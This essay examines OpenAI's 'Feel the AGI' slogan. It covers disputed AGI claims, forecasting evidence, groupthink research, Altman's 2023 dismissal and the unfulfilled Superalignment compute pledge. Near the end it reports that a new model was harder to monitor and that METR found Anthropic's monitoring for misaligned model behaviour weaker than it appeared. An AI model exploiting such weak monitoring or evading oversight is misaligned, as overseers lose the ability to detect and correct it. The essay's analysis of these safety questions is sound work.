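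Brockman can be partly defended against these charges, though. He told Stratechery that OpenAI had originally expected a moment when everyone would agree that AGI had arrived, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that one of three models (the previous one, Astra or the next) would cross most people's threshold. His answer is vague, but it may be honest, since the situation is itself unclear. The interviewer also noticed that the launch announcement was matter-of-fact and full of practical uses, and asked whether OpenAI thought of AI as a tool rather than as "creating God". Brockman said that the company chose such language carefully and that people must keep control of AI forever. OpenAI also admitted at the launch that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models, which a company would not say to increase sales.

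Jensen Huang is harder to defend. He is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that he made the declaration in response to Astra. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that he had already announced it in March, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. On an earnings call in August, he dismissed AGI as a senseless milestone and said it had already arrived for certain tasks. His September announcement mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. He may well have believed it each time, but his statements are better evidence of demand for Nvidia's chips than of AGI.

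### The forecasts and what followed

Whether AGI is near is a separate question from whether people at OpenAI had good grounds for thinking so, and the record helps more with the first. A belief isn't false because people make a ritual of it or profit from it, and it can turn out to be true even if they held it for poor reasons. If AGI arrives in 2030, everyone who chanted in 2022 will have been right, including anyone who joined in only because the chief scientist was watching.

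In 2023 Sutskever thought superintelligence could arrive within ten years, by 2033. In November 2025 he told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to twenty years away, or between 2030 and 2045. Neither deadline has passed. Under the second forecast, nearly two decades could go by without such a system before he was proved wrong, which gives some support to Heaven's complaint about flexibility. But the forecast was also cautious for someone whose company depended on investors' expectations, since Altman and Son had both predicted AGI by 2030.

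AI has improved a great deal in the year since, but not obviously in the way Sutskever was waiting for. Today's agents mostly remember things by writing notes to themselves. Brockman told Stratechery that this approach had gone "unreasonably far", and that whether a system's memory is in the model itself or in a notepad is a detail. Someone who thinks, as Sutskever did, that AI still can't learn like a person may disagree.

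*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the best evidence on whether sober people saw this progress coming. In the summer and autumn of 2022, shortly before the chant, the institute asked 169 people to forecast developments in AI and other fields. About half were experts, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Three years later the institute compared their forecasts with the results on four measures of AI progress: three standard tests and a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given the actual results a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the gold medal, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

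So in 2022 the people with the best reputations for calm judgement underestimated how fast AI would progress, and anyone at OpenAI who felt that progress would be fast was closer to the truth. This doesn't show that the feeling was a reliable guide, because the study didn't score Sutskever or his colleagues, and a machine that does well on four measures may still be far from AGI.

Later results are more impressive than test scores. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software-based tasks. The length had been about an hour in March 2025 and was now up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable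 answers. The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in the same month.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got a less flattering result that November when it tested models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, it reported that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model Brockman had launched with his welcome to the AGI era, averaged 65% of that standard. On research tasks, the models relied on first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch's tasks are a small sample from one employer. But OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and these results make it hard to believe that Astra does.

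### How the critique has aged

Some of what the critics wrote in 2025 now looks wrong. AI Now endorsed the view that AI cannot create and can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't a remix in any useful sense. AI Now also objected that the industry was judging progress by narrow tests with clear answers, which are poor proxies for curing cancer. That objection is still fair for cancer but much weaker for mathematics. Hao's "tiny possibility on the far-off horizon" is hard to reconcile with METR's measurements, whenever one expects AGI.

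To support that phrase, Hao told Scientific American that roughly 75% of long-standing AI researchers who are not beholden to the industry "do not think we are on the path" to AGI. She was probably thinking of a 2025 survey, described by AI Now, in which the Association for the Advancement of AI questioned nearly 500 researchers and 76% said that *scaling up current approaches* was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That claim is narrower, because someone who agrees with it can still expect AGI soon by another method. Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, so he might well have agreed with the 76%.

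Other parts of the critique have held up, and the events of 2026 have strengthened one of them. Critics said that AGI had no fixed meaning and that companies would define it to suit themselves. In February, March and September of that year, leaders of OpenAI and Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived, and between those announcements Altman said it was still slightly in the future. Better models haven't made these claims easier to check or resolved Hao's question to the boomer about who would pay for the food.

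## Shared conviction and safety decisions at OpenAI

Sincere people with good evidence can still make bad decisions together if they stop questioning one another once they agree. Some critics therefore see "Feel the AGI" as a sign of groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis introduced in 1971 for a close-knit group's habit of valuing agreement over a realistic look at the alternatives. If OpenAI suffered from groupthink, its safety decisions in 2023 and 2024 should show it. Much about those decisions is on record because Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company, and several of the people involved testified in May 2026.

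### What groupthink is

Janis based his account on case histories of American policy disasters, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. As Aldag (2022) explains in *Groupthink*, Janis thought that only cohesive groups fall into groupthink, but that cohesion alone isn't enough. The group must also have organizational faults, such as isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a preferred answer, no methodical way to make decisions, or members who share the same outlook. Stress makes groupthink more likely, especially when nobody sees a better option than the leader's.

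Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and stereotype their opponents. They pressure dissenters, keep quiet about their own doubts and assume that everyone else agrees, while self-appointed "mindguards" keep unwelcome information out. He insisted that a diagnosis required practically all of these symptoms, along with the conditions that lead to groupthink and defective decision-making.

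OpenAI fits this list a little too easily. A company whose mission is to benefit all of humanity will tend to take its own morality for granted, but so will other organizations with humanitarian missions, such as the Red Cross.

The theory has also done poorly in tests. Aldag describes a 2000 experiment in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of its predictions. Two were supported, and seven results were significant in the opposite direction. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, judges the theory more favorably but concludes that cohesion is a weak predictor of groupthink both in the laboratory and in historical cases. There is better evidence for the theory's claims about leaders. In several experiments, groups with a directive leader came up with fewer solutions, and in one of them they tended to give in when the leader stated a preference early. There is also some support for the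 claim that poor decision procedures contribute to groupthink.

If that is right, it matters more that Sutskever led the chant than that OpenAI's staff were close. Staff who enjoy a party together are unlikely to make bad decisions because of it. The risk is greater when the chief scientist, who also sits on the board, announces the answer to the field's biggest open question and everyone shouts it back.

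### Whether chanting together changes people

Armies and churches have long had people march, sing and chant in unison, presumably because they think it affects the group. In *Synchrony and Cooperation* (2009), Wiltermuth and Heath ran three experiments to test whether acting in unison affects cooperation. In the third, they put 105 people into groups of three and gave them headphones playing "O Canada". Some groups sang the words "O Canada" in time with each other, and others sang and moved plastic cups in time. In a third condition, each person heard the song at a different tempo, so their singing and cup movements were out of step. A control group read the lyrics silently.

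Everyone then played a game for money. In each of five rounds, each player had ten tokens and could keep them or put them into a common pot. A kept token paid its owner 50 cents, while a token in the pot paid each of the three players 25 cents. Each player earned $5 in a round if everyone kept all their tokens and $7.50 if everyone gave them all. But a player always earned more by keeping tokens, whatever the others did.

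The groups that had sung in time gave more and kept giving, while contributions from the out-of-step groups fell by the last round. Players who had sung in time earned an average of $6.49, compared with $5.79 for those who had sung out of step and $5.96 for the silent readers. Those who had sung in time felt more like a team but no happier, and moving the cups made no difference.

The result has not held up well. In *Expectancy Effects Threaten the Inferential Validity of Synchrony-Prosociality Research* (2022), Atwood, Schachner and Mehr report that Schachner and a colleague repeated the procedure twice in 2010 with experimenters who didn't know which groups had been in time, and cooperation did not increase. In a 2016 meta-analysis, the effect on behaviour could not be distinguished from zero when only studies with that precaution were included. Atwood and colleagues also described Wiltermuth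 and Heath's first experiment, in which people walked in step, to 216 people who did no walking themselves, and asked them to predict how the walkers would feel. The original participants may have behaved as they thought people should after such an exercise, although Atwood and colleagues don't rule out a real effect.

None of these studies took place in an AI lab. Even if the effect is real, it concerns cooperation rather than belief. People can give up 25 cents to help two strangers without adopting their views on when AGI will arrive. OpenAI's safety decisions are better evidence of what the shared conviction did there.

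### The pledge and the memo

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The company admitted that it had no way of controlling a superintelligence. Sutskever had turned to safety work by then, and in 2026 he still thought the team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

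Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the board's vote in November 2023, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He was therefore already considering it when he led the chant at the 2022 holiday party, so the chant had not made him defer to Altman, whatever its effect on others.

At the board's request, Sutskever compiled a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. He and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Murati testified that her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Helen Toner, who sat on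 the board with Sutskever, testified that there was no single cause for Altman's removal, but a pattern of behaviour to do with his honesty and his resistance to oversight by the board, Fortune (2026) reports.

A company with no interest in AGI might also dismiss someone for this. But Sutskever himself testified that such conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. Fortune reported the day after the dismissal that he had also disagreed with Altman about how fast to commercialize AI. That dispute probably mattered, but the testimony is mostly about honesty. It comes from people who had fallen out with Altman, whereas Bret Taylor, who now chairs OpenAI, told the same court that Altman had been forthright with him. An outside inquiry into the allegations might have settled the matter, but according to Tech Brew it ended without a written report.

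The directors who dismissed Altman fit Janis's description better than the employees do. Four people decided in secret, under stress, and with little idea of what would follow. Sutskever told the court that his colleagues had rushed, lacked experience and taken "legal advice that wasn't very good". After the dismissal, he stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first that Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Janis expected groupthink to leave people without a plan for what might go wrong. But the board had asked for evidence before it acted, and a board has obvious reasons not to consult widely about firing a chief executive.

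### The staff letter

The board dismissed Altman on a Friday. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or 97%, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the three directors holding out reinstated him and resigned. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports these figures and says that staff had pressed Sutskever all weekend to change sides. He did so, and Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, quote him as saying he "deeply regrets" his role. He explained in court that he had signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat.

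Groups of 770 people hardly ever reach 97% agreement, and conformity surely explains some of the signatures. Once several hundred people had signed, anyone who hadn't was one of the few employees not supporting the man likely to return as their boss. But many of them also admired Altman, and they had money at stake. Fortune (2023) reported that a sale of employees' shares had been under way, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Those shares would be worth very little if everyone left. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), relaying Business Insider, adds that staff didn't want to work at Microsoft. If the threat to move there was partly a bluff, signing was a much smaller commitment than it looked.

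Employees could have signed out of conformity, loyalty or financial interest, so the number of signatures doesn't show their motives and is only weak evidence of belief in AGI. A believer might have signed because the work would otherwise move to Microsoft, where no non-profit board would oversee it, and a sceptic might have signed for the share sale. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, describes a company "marching in lockstep" that week, united by its mission. But she also notes that hundreds of people had joined since ChatGPT came out, often from product, sales and marketing. Many of those who signed had probably never been present when Sutskever led a chant.

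The staff also had to decide without seeing the 52 pages. The board's public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid", and it gave no examples. Employees who relied on that information and backed the person they knew weren't necessarily failing to think critically.

### What happened to the 20%

The Superalignment team never got the computing power it was promised, according to half a dozen sources who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. One of them said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the fourth year. Tech Brew cites a later report in *The New Yorker* that the team got only around 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on the oldest hardware. That is less than half of even 5% a year, but the comparison is rough because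 OpenAI had promised a share of the computing power it had in July 2023, and its total was presumably growing.

OpenAI's researchers could ask for extra computing power between quarterly budgets, and Kahn's sources say that management routinely turned Sutskever's team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the news, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. Murati shared Sutskever's doubts about Altman but, by this account, helped refuse his team's requests, which makes it hard to divide these people neatly into a safety faction and a product faction.

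Five of the sources said the team's shortage of chips got worse after the November dismissal. Sutskever never came back to work, and he had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over them. Another source said the team had been short from the start. Both accounts may be true, but if the shortage began that early, OpenAI was neglecting its pledge while Sutskever, who had urged colleagues to "feel the AGI," was still its chief scientist and a director.

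Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members. By August the company had lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

Few of them criticized the company openly. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested shares if they criticized it. Altman said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it, and that the company had never used it. Even so, the clause could explain their silence as well as Janis's self-censorship could, and people who keep quiet to protect their savings may still disagree strongly.

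### One belief, several policies

The charge of groupthink is hard to reconcile with how much people at OpenAI fought. Researchers worried about safety had already left to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. Sutskever tried to remove the chief executive, and Leike resigned and publicly said why. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left the same month as Leike, made nearly the opposite complaint to groupthink, warning that technology companies can weaken internal critics by sowing division among them.

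People who believed AGI was near also disagreed over what to do about it. Leike and Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should set resources aside for the dangers of systems that didn't exist yet. Altman and Brockman answered Leike's thread with a post calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, with less reliance on theory about future models. That was a reasonable position, and by 2025 Sutskever had moved some way towards it, favouring the gradual release of AI. Other believers think careful people should hurry so that careless ones don't build AGI first. The slogan is compatible with all of these policies, and OpenAI kept it after Sutskever left. By early 2026 the words were on plaques and merchandise in its offices.

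A stronger version of the groupthink worry is that the believers argued about everything except whether to build AGI at all. Those who left for Anthropic went on to build AI there. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition, quoted by Calcalist, that he left because he "had a big new vision", and his new company aims to build superintelligence. In the days after Altman's dismissal, the remaining directors met with Anthropic to discuss a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. When people at OpenAI doubted that the right people were building AGI, they looked for different people to build it. People who are sure AGI is coming will naturally ask only who should build it, and the phrase "Feel the AGI" seems to assume that it is coming.

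They had given the alternative some thought. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking a lot about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He may have been right, since one company that stops doesn't stop the others. But whether AI can be stopped depends partly on what the leading developers want, and by 2023 Altman was running the leading one, so a premise that was reasonable for him in 2015 needed another look.

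At least one director seems to have considered this. In their letter, the staff complained that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That is a defensible position for a non-profit with a duty to humanity, at least if the company has become dangerous. The employees cited the statement as evidence that the directors were unfit to serve.

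### Whether the companies have become "much more paranoid"

In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever predicted that AI companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety once AI felt powerful to them. If so, progress in AI would produce both caution and the conviction that he had once tried to spread by chanting.

Some later statements by lab leaders fit his prediction. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026), the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers were suing the four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law so that the companies could talk about safety. Altman said that safety work did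 not need to wait for a waiver.

The companies' actions have been less impressive. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that same month despite admitting that it was harder to monitor than earlier models, which a paranoid company would not have done. On 9 November, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with six countries. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), notes that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China didn't sign.

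After a year of such fast progress, it would be harder for Sutskever to reply that AI doesn't feel powerful enough yet, and if people get used to things as quickly as he says, the feeling may never come. More likely, the leaders are worried but each expects the others to carry on. Amodei's request would fit this explanation, because permission to talk about safety matters most to companies that are afraid to slow down alone. In that case, a stronger feeling wouldn't change much without an agreement between the companies.

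METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training, so the reassurance will weaken as the models improve.
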